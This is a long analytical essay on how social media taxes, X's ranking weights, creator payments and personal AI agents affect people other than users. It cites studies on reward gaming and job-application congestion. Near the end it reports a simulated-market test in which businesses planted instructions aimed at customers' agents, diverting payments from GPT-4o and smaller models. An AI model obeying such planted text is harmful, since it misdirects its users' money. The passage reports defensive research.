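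Since January 2026, Chicago has taxed social media companies 50 cents a month for each active user above the first 100,000. City officials justify the tax with research on social media and mental health, according to WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Chicago Over First in the Nation Social Media Tax*, and the mayor wants to spend the money on services such as mental health clinics. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued in March. In June the case was still at an early stage, and the city hadn't yet counted the revenue in its budget, according to Beecher Local's *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan* (2026).

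Illinois followed in June 2026 with a 10% tax on receipts from targeted ads and a monthly fee based on how many residents a platform collects data from. Under the rates that EY (2026) lists, a platform with 2 million users in Illinois would owe $665,000 a month, or about 33 cents per user. The fee starts in January 2027 unless the courts stop it. NetChoice challenged both the tax and the fee in September (Talamonti, 2026, *Illinois sued over digital tax, fee*).

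Several other states tax digital advertising. Washington passed its tax in 2025 and faces a legal challenge, and Utah was the last state to enact one before Illinois, according to TaxProf Blog's *Illinois Enacts Several New Digital Taxes* (2026).

None of these taxes puts a price on an externality. Chicago's rationale comes closest to that idea, but a platform there pays $6 a year for each additional user, whether it shows that user insults or birthday photos. Under Maryland's tax, a company at the top rate with $100 million in Maryland ad revenue would owe $10 million for either feed. The Illinois fee may lead platforms to collect data from fewer people, and Chicago's tax may make them less interested in users who bring in under 50 cents a month, but neither gives platforms a reason to rank harmful posts lower.

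### Choosing between a tax and a changed score

A platform knows much more than a government about individual posts. It can predict that one viewer will laugh at a joke and forget it while another will send it to a neighbor. A tax that charges the same amount for showing the joke to either viewer doesn't account for that difference.

A government also has trouble choosing the tax rate. Kazemi and Mihalcea cite an estimate that fake news cost the world $78 billion in one year, half of it through the stock market. A Pigouvian tax needs to match the damage done by showing a false post one more time, which can't be worked out from that total. They suggest choosing a target for reducing misinformation and setting the tax to meet it, as governments can do with carbon taxes. This is more practical, but the tax is then based on how much misinformation voters or officials will tolerate rather than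 on measured harm.

Measuring a platform's overall rate of exposure to harmful posts is much easier than measuring the harm of each post. If auditors drew 100,000 random impressions and independent reviewers called 1% of them harmful, the margin of sampling error would be about ±0.06 percentage points. Larger samples wouldn't fix reviewers' mistakes or disagreements about what is harmful. The best argument for an exposure tax is probably that auditors would only have to measure the overall rate, while the platform would use its own data to work out which posts to demote.

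The auditors would have to be independent because a platform would owe more tax if it reported a higher exposure rate. If a platform owed $100 million at a rate of 1%, and the bill rose in proportion, its own researchers could add $50 million by finding that the true rate was 1.5%. Popa-Wyatt and Deshmukh propose that outside auditors calculate the rate from internal company data, much as accountants audit a company's finances. If a platform changes its ranker voluntarily, finding harm doesn't raise its tax bill, but it doesn't have to act on the finding. When Facebook's researchers found problems with downstream MSI, Zuckerberg didn't want a broader fix if it meant a material loss of MSI.

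Platforms can act much faster than legislatures. Facebook could stop counting angry reactions by changing one number, while Maryland was still fighting over its digital advertising tax five years after passing it. But a company can reverse its own change just as quickly and without telling anyone.

An elected legislature has a better claim than a company to decide which harms count, but it is also more tempted to tax criticism of itself. Kazemi and Mihalcea argue that a misinformation tax avoids government regulation of speech because each platform chooses its own response. But the cheapest response will often be to demote whatever the regulator has listed, which limits that freedom. Popa-Wyatt's independent regulator would help, though governments usually decide who runs such bodies.

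In the United States, free-speech law strongly favors voluntary changes because the First Amendment limits governments, not how private companies rank posts. Maryland's exemption of broadcast news media from its digital advertising tax violated the First Amendment, according to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026). NetChoice makes a similar complaint about Chicago's exemption for "bona fide news", as Sales Tax Institute's *Chicago Rolls Out Social Media Amusement Tax* reports. If exempting news is enough to invalidate a tax, a levy that depends on the content of every post would probably be harder to defend. Popa-Wyatt replies that the levy leaves speech free and charges only for amplification, but an American court might see choosing which posts to amplify as speech too. A tax on all shares would be easier to defend because it doesn't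 depend on what posts say.

A company that pays a digital advertising tax may pass the cost on to its customers. Maryland's law prohibited companies from listing the tax as a separate surcharge on customers' bills, but a federal appeals court struck down that rule in 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Maryland Digital Advertising Tax Struck Down*. If Google adds the tax to its prices, a local plumber who advertises there pays part of it. If a platform changes its ranking voluntarily, viewers lose posts they enjoyed, the people who wrote those posts lose their audience, and shareholders lose money if people visit less. A tax that changes the ranking causes the same losses, and someone must also pay the tax.

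Unlike a change to the ranking objective, a tax raises money, which Popa-Wyatt and Deshmukh would spend on fighting online harm. Pigou's reasoning doesn't require the government to compensate victims, so even under a perfect tax, people harmed by posts that still appear in feeds might get nothing.

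## X's reply weights and creator payments: gaming a reward for social effects

X rewards authors for starting conversations. Its ranker raises a post's score when the viewer seems likely to reply, and the company pays some creators according to the attention their posts get. Replies are a reasonable sign that people benefit from each other, but authors can also get them by picking fights, begging or using software.

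### Which weights X uses

Published accounts give different weights for a reply, mostly because they quote different versions of the code. Twitter released its first weights in 2023. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, an early analysis from a New York University research center, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter soon changed those weights. In the updated list in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, a reply is worth 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes.

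The older code also contains a set of weights that are all zero. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) counts 30 of them. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* says that these are placeholders and that the real values were in a separate repository.

When X released new code in January 2026, it left the weights out. Some guides made up numbers to show how the formula worked, and others, including PiunikaWeb (2026), presented the 2023 weights as current. On August 13, X added the weights it actually uses.

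| Predicted action | 2023, after the update | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | no separate weight |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | no separate weight | 20 |

Some researchers still use the old values. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), published a month after the August release, simulates X with a weight of 13.5 for a reply and an assumed 2 for a quote post. X now gives both a weight of 5.

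The August numbers are already out of date too. Mick reports in a December 3 thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, that the weight on "not interested" has gone from −43.2 to −55.72 since August, and concludes that this response now hurts authors more. But the weight on a like has also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty has fallen from 86 times the weight on a like to 79 times.

The weights in X's August release apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of likes and reports. After the release, many people divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a correction the next day, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report. Reports are on average more than 1,000 times less likely than likes. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a typical post and a 0.002% chance of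 reporting it, the possible like adds 0.01 to the score and the possible report subtracts 0.0047, less than half as much.

The weights don't directly measure how much X values each action. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a comment in the code explains that the weights also compensate for how rarely people take each action.

### Rewarding replies that get an answer

The 75 points in the 2023 formula were for the chance that the viewer would reply and the author would then engage with the reply. This comes closer to measuring a benefit to other people than a count of replies does. An author who answers a question probably thought it was worth answering, the person who asked gets a response, and others can learn from the exchange. A heckler also can't produce this signal alone, because the author has to engage.

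But an author can produce it with little effort. Suppose a viewer has a 1% chance of replying to a post, and its author engages with one reply in ten. The two reply terms add 0.135 + 0.075, or 0.21, to the score. If the author starts writing "thanks!" under every reply and the model learns to predict this, the terms add 0.135 + 0.75, or 0.885. The post's score from replies more than quadruples, although nobody has learned anything from the thanks, and it would rise just as much if the author answered every reply with an insult.

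The 2026 formula instead bases the reply weight partly on the relationship between the viewer and the author. X adds 15 to the weight when the post is an original one and the two follow each other. At a 1% chance of a reply, this term adds 0.2 to the score of a friend's original post and 0.05 to a stranger's. X then multiplies the stranger's whole score by 0.75. Like the closeness multiplier in Facebook's 2018 formula, the bonus is based on the assumption that conversations between friends do more good, but it also applies when friends quarrel.

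Some evidence suggests that replies were a poor guide to what viewers wanted. Epstein and colleagues recorded the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and used a standard list of 19 values to compare the values the posts expressed with the users' own. X was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The clash showed up mainly in replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the feed seemed to learn a lot from them, Epstein told 404 Media in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

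The study was observational, so it can't show that the weight on replies caused the amplification. It also predates the current ranker. Some people want to argue with posts they think are wrong, so a reply to such a post doesn't always mean the feed has failed.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted the criticism in a response that 404 Media quoted. He said the reply predictor had contributed most to people seeing ragebait, and that a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. But in the code from August, the boost adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes it four times as large, not fifteen. Bier may have misdescribed the change, or X may have used a different setting in July. He gave no figures for ragebait and didn't explain how X measured it. The boost moves friends' posts above angry ones, so it does little for users with few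 mutual follows.

### Paying for attention

X began sharing advertising revenue with creators in July 2023. At first it paid creators for ads that X's paying subscribers saw among the replies to the creators' posts, so a long argument earned more than a short one. In late 2024 it switched to paying for engagement from those subscribers, wherever the ads appeared.

Counting only subscribers makes fake audiences more expensive, because each fake account needs a subscription. But creators must also subscribe before X will pay them, so they can count as one another's audience. If ten creators reply to everything the others post, each post gets nine replies from paying users even if no one else reads it.

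By July 2026, X was trying to stop specific tricks. Creators who ask for engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replies, now lose their payments and risk suspension, according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026). X also improved its detection of copied posts. If someone adds a watermark or an intro to another person's video, X now credits the views that earn money to the original uploader. Bier said X had found 1.5 million stolen posts in one payment cycle, but it's hard to say how common copying is without knowing how many posts X checked.

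Mick describes labels in X's newest code for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X's documentation says that predicted replies no longer add to the score of a post labeled as reply bait. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule is in force, because one switch isn't public. Other labels last 30 days and cover gibberish, replies posted to strangers within seconds, and AI-written replies, which X calls "llm slop".

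These labels are good evidence that X has a problem with generated replies and reply spam, but they don't show how big the problem is or whether the payments caused it. People were provoking each other on Twitter long before the payments began. X could test the effect of the payments by comparing creators who only just qualified with those who narrowly missed. If the first group's posts became angrier after they joined, more than the second group's did over the same period, the money would be a likely cause.

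### Comment pods

Members of engagement pods on LinkedIn get similar results without direct payment. If 20 members each comment on every other member's posts, every post starts with 19 comments, which can make an ordinary post look like the start of a popular discussion.

How much joining a pod helps depends on the ranker. Under LinkedIn's original rule for neglected authors, someone who could count on 19 comments would have received almost no bonus, so joining a pod meant giving it up. A ranker that uses a post's existing popularity to predict responses may instead reward the pod, because the pod's comments can raise the interest it predicts from strangers.

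A personalized ranker has some protection against gaming, because if the same 19 people always comment, a good model should learn that those 19 are likely to respond and that everyone else isn't. This protection works less well against X's rings of paid creators, because their replies can earn money even if the posts never reach anyone outside the ring.

### High scores and lucky errors

Pods and reply bait are examples of a Goodhart effect, in which a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimizes or rewards it. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart. These effects can also arise when nobody is trying to cheat.

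Suppose a platform estimates how much each post benefits people other than the viewer. Each measurement $m$ is the true effect $t$ plus an error. The effects and errors are independent, have normal (bell-shaped) distributions and average zero. For posts with a given measurement, the average true effect is

$$E[t\mid m]=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}\,m$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the true effects and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, a post measured at 4 is worth 2 on average. If the error variance is three times as large, it is worth 1. A post can get a high measurement because it does a lot of good or because the error happened to be in its favor, and ranking puts both kinds at the top.

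The gap is large when a ranker picks one post from many. With both variances equal to 1 and 500 candidates, the highest measurement will be about 4.3 on average, but the post that gets it will be worth only about 2.1. The best post in the pool would be worth about 3. The ranker still does much better than choosing at random, which would give an average of zero.

### Mistaking correlation for cause

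A platform could measure replies and benefits perfectly and still misunderstand why they go together. Suppose close friends reply to 10% of each other's posts and gain 5 units of benefit from staying in touch, while strangers reply to 1% and gain nothing. In the platform's data, a 9-percentage-point higher reply rate comes with 5 more units of benefit. The platform then finds posts by strangers that provoke 10% of viewers to reply. It expects a gain of 5 units but gets none, because friendship caused both the higher reply rate and the benefit.

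More data of the same kind would only make the platform more confident in its mistaken conclusion. The platform needs an experiment that changes who replies to whom, like the one in which Eckles and colleagues encouraged Facebook users to comment on their friends' posts.

### Effort that improves the post and effort that doesn't

Authors also respond to the weights, sometimes in useful ways. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by a marketing agency, noted the 20 points for copying a post's link and advised clients to write posts that are complete in themselves, so that readers know whom to send them to. This advice may lead to better posts, but an author may also just ask everyone to copy the link. According to Mick, X has a separate check for such requests.

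Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, study what weights a platform should choose when authors respond to them. In their model, two producers compete to be first in one user's feed, and one has a more valuable post. The platform ranks them by a weighted sum of predicted behaviors, such as clicks and likes. Each behavior has three properties:

- *Value-faithfulness* is how much more likely the user is to take the action on the better post than on the worse one.
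- *Variance* is the amount of random error in the platform's predictions of the action.
- *Strategy-robustness* is how costly it is for a producer to raise the prediction without improving the post.

The best weights for the user are proportional to

$$\frac{\text{value-faithfulness}}{\text{variance}}$$

If shares are twice as faithful as likes but the variance in predicting them is four times as large, a share should get half the weight of a like.

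The formula helps explain why X's weight for copying a link is 40 times its weight for a like. Suppose copying is just as good a sign of value but 40 times rarer, so the difference in its probability between good and bad posts is 40 times smaller. If the typical prediction error is also 40 times smaller, the variance is 1,600 times smaller, and the best weight is 40 times that of a like. But models have fewer examples of rare actions to learn from, so the error may not shrink that much. If the variance is only 40 times smaller, which is roughly what happens when a platform estimates a rate by counting, the best weight is the same as for a like. X hasn't published its prediction errors, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

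A behavior's strategy-robustness, or how hard it is to manipulate, doesn't affect which weights are best for the user. Manipulation is equally hard for both producers, so they put the same effort into it and the effects cancel out. If their posts would score 1 and 0.8 and each adds 0.5 through clickbait, the scores become 1.5 and 1.3 and the order stays the same. Producers are better off when the platform favors behaviors that are hard to manipulate, because they waste less effort. They also waste little effort when predictions are extremely noisy or extremely accurate, because a bit more manipulation is then unlikely to change whose post ranks first.

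This result depends heavily on both producers having equal costs. If the better producer refuses to use clickbait and the other doesn't, their posts score 1 and 1.3, and the user sees the worse post first. The model also assumes that manipulation doesn't change a post's value, but a party that turns its posts into attacks to get more replies makes them worse for readers as well as for the people it attacks. Milli and colleagues note that the result would also fail if effort improved the posts. So in practice, users probably do benefit when feeds rank by behaviors that are hard to fake.

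Milli and colleagues tested the formula for users on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They assumed that the "love" reaction showed value and judged other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. They calculated weights from each month's data in 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links. Accounting for variance moved weight from likes to "wow" reactions. The resulting rankings scored higher on this measure of value, contained less misinformation and linked to better sources than rankings based on value-faithfulness alone or on Facebook's rule that every emoji counts as five likes.

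The improvements in misinformation and source quality are the more convincing results, because the formula wasn't designed to produce them. But no users saw the rankings, and publishers had no chance to respond. If Facebook had announced that "wow" now counted for much more, publishers would soon have written more headlines meant to amaze people.

### When coordination helps

Users, like authors, can behave strategically, and this isn't always bad for others. According to Mick, a post's 32nd like on X gives strangers another way to find it. Suppose 40 deaf users want more captioned videos, and each like takes a little effort. One person's like achieves almost nothing unless about 31 others like the same video, so they might all decide not to bother. If they agree to like the captioned videos they find useful, some of those videos will reach other deaf people whose interest the ranker hadn't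 detected.

A pod uses the same method, but its members like each other's posts regardless of quality, so the platform can't tell helpful coordination from harmful just by finding people who act together. It could show a group's posts to a random sample of outsiders and see whether they respond. If the captioned videos are useful, at least some outsiders should respond, while a pod's dull posts should get little interest. This test would still favor ragebait, which outsiders also reply to.

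### Defenses and their costs

The most direct way to check a reward is a holdout experiment, in which the platform turns off the reply bonus for a random group of viewers and later checks whether they and the people they talk to are better or worse off than other users. X's code includes a way to withhold posts from a fixed random share of viewers, but the published setting is zero, according to JOPR. If the bonus works, people in the holdout get worse feeds during the experiment. The experiment also misses much of the effect of gaming, because viewers with and without the bonus see the same bait. To measure that effect, a platform would have to turn off the reward for a random group of authors.

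Shrinkage corrects for lucky errors by multiplying each measurement by its reliability, the fraction in the formula above. This can change the order of posts. Suppose a newcomer's post measures 4, with an error variance three times that of the true effects, and an established author's post measures 2.5, with an error variance equal to that of the true effects. After shrinkage they score 1 and 1.25, so the established author's post ranks first. This is the best guess about those two posts, but if a platform always ranks this way, newcomers get few chances to prove themselves. X partly offsets this kind of disadvantage by lifting some little-seen posts to around 16th place in people's feeds. Shrinkage also doesn't correct for a pod, because the pod's comments look like plenty of reliable data.

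A cap limits how much anyone can gain from one trick. X limits the gain from repeated posting by multiplying the scores of an author's second, third and fourth posts in a batch by about 0.63, 0.44 and 0.34, with a minimum of 0.25. This makes it harder for one account to fill a feed, but it lowers the scores of a local reporter posting updates about a flood as much as a spammer's. The spammer can avoid the penalty by spreading posts across four accounts, but the reporter probably has only one.

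X has also built a rule, now switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post gets more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. Mick says X calls this pattern "negativity". People may repost an outrageous claim without liking it, but they also do this with flood warnings and missing-person notices.

A platform could wait for outcomes that are harder to fake, such as whether two people who exchanged replies are still talking a month later. Pods could still fake this, but it would take much more work. The main drawback is that the platform would have less data. If 1% of viewers reply and 5% of those are still in touch with the author after a month, the platform gets one positive example per 2,000 showings instead of one per 100. X's feed also drops posts after about 48 hours, so the result would come too late to affect the post's own ranking and could only help train the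 model. Payments are easier to delay, since X could hold back part of a creator's money until it had checked the replies.

Hiding the weights makes gaming less precise, but people can still guess them. When X kept them secret in early 2026, creators got old numbers instead. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing that a weight is causing harm. *A Code-Level Audit of X* found a subtler option in the older code, which could multiply the weights by a random number that changed daily for each user. It was off by default, and its purpose isn't clear. Randomness like this would make the weights harder for outsiders to work out, but it would put some posts in the wrong order.

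Human auditors can see that 19 comments reading "Great insight!" aren't a conversation, which formulas miss. Penalties have to be large enough to make up for the cases that auditors don't catch. If bait earns a creator an extra $20 a month and getting caught costs $100 in lost payments, X needs to catch at least 20% of offenders each month to make baiting unprofitable. But stricter enforcement also penalizes more innocent people. Until early December, X's reply-spam labels could apply to people answering a reply to their own post, behavior that the 75-point bonus had once rewarded.

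X now lets some users download a summary of the labels on their accounts and posts, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. This helps people find mistakes, but also helps spammers learn which of their tricks X has noticed.

In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann calls X's 2026 code release less transparent than it seems, because a trained model now selects the posts. The code shows that a reply is worth 5 points, but an outside auditor would have to run the model on real posts and viewers to find out whether it predicts more replies for insults than for questions.

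## Personal AI agents and the people they affect besides their users

X can limit AI-written replies because every post on X passes through its systems. A personal AI agent is a program that acts for one person, for example by booking a table or applying for a job. It can send messages almost anywhere, so often no single company can see or limit the combined effects of many agents.

An agent that serves only its user is like a feed scored only for its viewer, with $\lambda = 0$. Either can fully satisfy that person while burdening others. A viewer who enjoys a cruel joke has no complaint about the feed that showed it, nor does a job seeker about an agent that sends 200 applications overnight.

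The burden that agents place on other people is harder to measure and correct than the burden from a feed ranker. A ranker affects others mostly through what the viewer does next, such as writing a reply, while an agent can write the reply itself, spend money or book the last table at a restaurant. Agents also work for separate users, whose interests may conflict, and come from different companies. Facebook can run an ego-cluster experiment to find out whether its ranker provokes insults, then change everyone's feed. But when agents from five companies send an employer 250 applications, none of those companies sees all of them, and the employer may not know which ones an agent wrote.

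### AI-written job applications

Suppose 100 equally qualified people compete for 20 jobs. Each sends 10 applications, so each job attracts 50, and employers choose at random. Then one applicant, Maria, gets an agent that applies to the other 10 jobs for her.

| | Maria's expected offers | Each other person's expected offers | Applications to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sends 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1,000 |
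| Only Maria sends 20 | 0.396 | 0.198 | 1,010 |
| Everyone sends 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2,000 |

Maria nearly doubles her expected offers. Each of her competitors loses about 0.002 of an offer, too little to notice, but together they lose as much as she gains. Once everyone has an agent, nobody's chances are better than before and employers have twice as much to read. Real applications can do more good than this because an agent may find a suitable job that its user would have missed.

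The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a marketplace where employers post short jobs and workers bid with a price and a cover letter. The site has a record of every application. In April 2023 it gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that writes a letter tailored to the job. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million bids from before and after the launch. They measured tailoring by how many important words a letter shared with the job post.

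Access to the tool made letters 0.16 standard deviations more tailored. It also seems to have raised a worker's chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by 0.38 percentage points, or 5.2% of the usual rate. That gain is uncertain because it could disappear if workers with and without access were already on slightly different trends. Because of interference, the comparison also misses any loss of employers' trust in letters that hurts both groups.

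So Cui and colleagues also checked how much a well-tailored letter helped. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows the extra chance of a callback associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring.

| Letters | Extra chance of a callback |
|---|---|
| Before the tool | 0.51 percentage points |
| After, written without the tool | 0.32 percentage points |
| After, written with the tool | 0.15 percentage points |

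Across all letters, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%. For people who didn't use the tool, the benefit of a well-tailored letter fell by more than a third, although some of them may have used ChatGPT instead. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or in pay, so the tool seems mainly to have changed which workers employers noticed. The link between callbacks and workers' reputation scores grew 22% stronger, which favors established workers over newcomers.

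Before AI, abler workers on Freelancer.com found it easier to write a tailored cover letter, so employers could use the letter to help judge ability. Reputation is a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, estimated that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. They modeled the market before AI and simulated what would happen if letters became useless as a signal. Employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages would fall by 5%, and workers' total surplus (what they gain from the market after their costs) by 4%. Employers would gain slightly, by less than 1%, because lower wages would make up for worse hires.

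The real rollout didn't lower wages, but the link between letters and callbacks was still about half as strong as before, and the data end five months after the launch. The simulation also changes only what letters reveal, so it leaves out the work of reading more of them.

Employers elsewhere seem to have more applications to read. Recruiters handle about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to Axios' *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (2026). At two minutes each, reading them would take nearly 10 hours instead of just over 3. Fortune (2026) quotes Daniel Chait, who runs the recruiting software company Greenhouse, on tools that cost about $20 and apply to as many jobs as the user likes. The average job on Greenhouse gets about 254 applicants. Fortune (2025) reported that applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year,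 partly because of AI tools.

It's hard to say how much of this AI caused. Applications per hire also rise when companies hire fewer people. The chief executive of Workable, another recruiting platform, estimates that mass-apply tools send about 10% of applications there, according to Recruiting Headlines' *How Recruiting Is Evolving in the Age of Mass-Apply Bots*. LinkedIn's chief executive puts the rise in applications since before the pandemic at only 30%, according to Burleigh's *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (2026). If that figure is per person, much of the growth in LinkedIn's total must come from more people applying. On iCIMS's platform, openings had about 33 applicants each, and applications had risen by just 9% in a year (iCIMS, 2025).

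More applications don't necessarily slow hiring either. HR Dive reports data from the software firm Employ showing that applications per job rose from 207 in 2024 to 258 in 2025, while the time to fill a job fell from 68 days to 64. One likely reason is that employers now use AI to filter applications. This filtering passes some of the burden back to applicants, including those who never used an agent. In a survey that Axios cites, only 21% of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people.

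### Direct and social alignment

An agent that gets Maria an interview by filling recruiters' inboxes has done what she wanted. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call this direct alignment, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals whether or not it imposes externalities on others. In social alignment, the system's goals fit those of society and take into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

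In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommender for a social media feed to maximize engagement, and it increases political polarization. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he cared about polarization but gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. Describing Mark's wishes more accurately would fix only the first problem.

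An agent can be socially aligned and still cause some harm. Korinek and Balwit point out that society lets companies take customers from each other as long as consumers benefit and the companies obey the law. An AI system that helps one of them compete can therefore be socially aligned even though the others lose. By the same reasoning, Maria's agent does nothing wrong by winning her a job that someone else wanted. The problem is the extra applications that give employers more to read without giving them a better choice of workers.

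People also disagree about what society should want. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that a system not contradict preferences that society broadly shares. Nearly everyone would agree that an honest cover letter is better than one with an invented degree, but there is no such agreement on whether 20 applications are too many.

When each job application took an hour to write, the effort limited how many each person sent without anyone having planned it, so nobody needed to agree on a number. Korinek and Balwit describe a similar change in surveillance. When surveillance took a lot of labor, governments watched few people, and a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. Cheap AI surveillance made new legal limits necessary.

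### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers can write rules about third parties into the documents that describe how their models should behave, as Anthropic does for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The document distinguishes Claude's "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts, from other people whose interests also deserve weight. Principals include users and businesses that build products with Claude. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. It should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions and may be suspicious of agents that act in bad faith.

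These rules would presumably let Claude make the strongest true case for Maria in a cover letter, but not invent a degree. It's less clear what they imply for her competitors, because the passage on negotiation is about people in the conversation, and the other 253 applicants for a typical job on Greenhouse aren't in it.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, discusses some harms to outsiders as mistakes in carrying out a task (OpenAI, 2025). One example is sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify. It suggests precautions such as controlling side effects, avoiding factual errors and staying within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in missing details of a task itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". It also commits the company to optimizing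 responses for the user's benefit, rather than for revenue or for time spent using the product that doesn't benefit the user. That commitment rules out the main temptation for companies that run feeds, but it doesn't protect the people who receive the agent's messages.

Anthropic's passage fits the hiring case better because it gives weight to other people's interests even when the agent makes no mistake. A truthful letter that Maria asked for isn't a mistake, however many similar letters the employer gets. But neither company's passage specifies how much of a recruiter's time a given improvement in Maria's chances is worth, as $\lambda$ and the welfare weights would.

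### Many agents in one market

A market can work badly even when each agent in it behaves well. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that agents will make it easier to search, communicate and agree on contracts, but they also expect agents to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. Their chapter is an economic analysis rather than an experiment, and they leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

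Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested some of these effects in a simulated market. Most of the team works at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 agents ordered for customers from 300 businesses, which also had agents. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. The customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The customer's gain from a purchase was

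$$U=V\times F-P$$

where $P$ is the price, $V$ is twice the average price of the items wanted, and $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If Maria wants food that costs $12 on average, $V$ is $24. Paying $10 for the right order gains her $14, and paying $10 at a restaurant without the live music she asked for loses her $10.

When a perfect search supplied the three best matches, agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. They did worse with a more realistic keyword search. Customers' total gain also fell when the list of results grew from 3 to 100, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

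Most models contacted only a few businesses, but Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every one on its list, and the extra inquiries didn't lead to better results. If all 100 customers had agents that did this, each with a list of 100 businesses, the businesses would have to answer 10,000 inquiries to make 100 sales. Bansal and colleagues scored the market only by customers' gains, so their results don't account for the work of answering those inquiries.

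The agents were also unfair to slower businesses. They accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and hardly ever took the third, so a restaurant could gain more by answering faster than by charging less. Bansal and colleagues estimated that being first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the advantage was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors (60% against 13.3%). In another test, a business added fake awards or instructions aimed at customers' agents to its description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely, but the instructions often got GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to that business instead of its honest competitors.

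The customers and businesses were invented, and no agent learned from earlier purchases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so the sizes of these mistakes are probably out of date. Better models won't necessarily reduce congestion, though, because it occurs in the example of the 20 jobs even though every agent does its work perfectly.

### Restraint, fees and bargaining

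One remedy is to add a term for effects on third parties to the agent's goals, like the Pigouvian adjustment in a feed. Suppose an offer is worth $1,000 to any applicant, and reading an application costs an employer $1. Maria's eleventh application has a 1-in-51 chance of success, so it is worth about $19.60 to her, but it also costs her competitors a total of $19.60. If her agent counts every effect equally, the application has a net value of −$1, and the agent doesn't send it.

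An agent that counted every loss to a competitor in this way would hardly compete at all, even when its user was the best person for the job. If it counted only the time spent reading applications, it would hold back only those with less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. That would stop the most careless mass applications, but everyone in the example would still send 20. To do better, the agent would have to know whether its user was more suitable than the other applicants, and it can't see their applications.

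An agent that shows restraint also puts its user at a disadvantage if other agents don't do the same. If everyone else sends 20 applications and Maria's agent sends 10, her expected offers fall to 0.1, half of what others get, and she would have a good reason to switch to another agent.

A limit on the receiving side avoids this problem because it applies to every agent, whatever its goals. If a job site allowed each of the 100 people only 10 applications, their chances would be the same as with 20, and employers would have half as much to read. A limit also makes an application a sign of real interest again, since people have to save theirs for the jobs they want most.

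Freelancer.com already limits bids. At the time of the study by Cui and colleagues, workers could make 6 bids a month for free, 50 for $4.99 or 100 for $8.95. Jobs still attracted about 51 bids on average, so these limits were probably too loose to prevent crowding. They also favored workers who could pay for more bids, and the 100-bid plan included the AI tool. A refundable deposit would be fairer than a fee if employers returned it to everyone who applied seriously, but someone would have to decide which applications were serious.

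Employers can also change which information they use. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) model an employer who sees people's qualifications and work history but must learn the rest from reports that applicants can manipulate. The more applicants differ in their ability to manipulate reports, the closer the best rule comes to ignoring the reports. On Freelancer.com, ignoring them would discard most of what employers want to know, because visible characteristics explained so little of workers' ability. Qian and Yu propose accepting people with strong records directly and letting some of the others qualify through their reports, which would give newcomers a chance.

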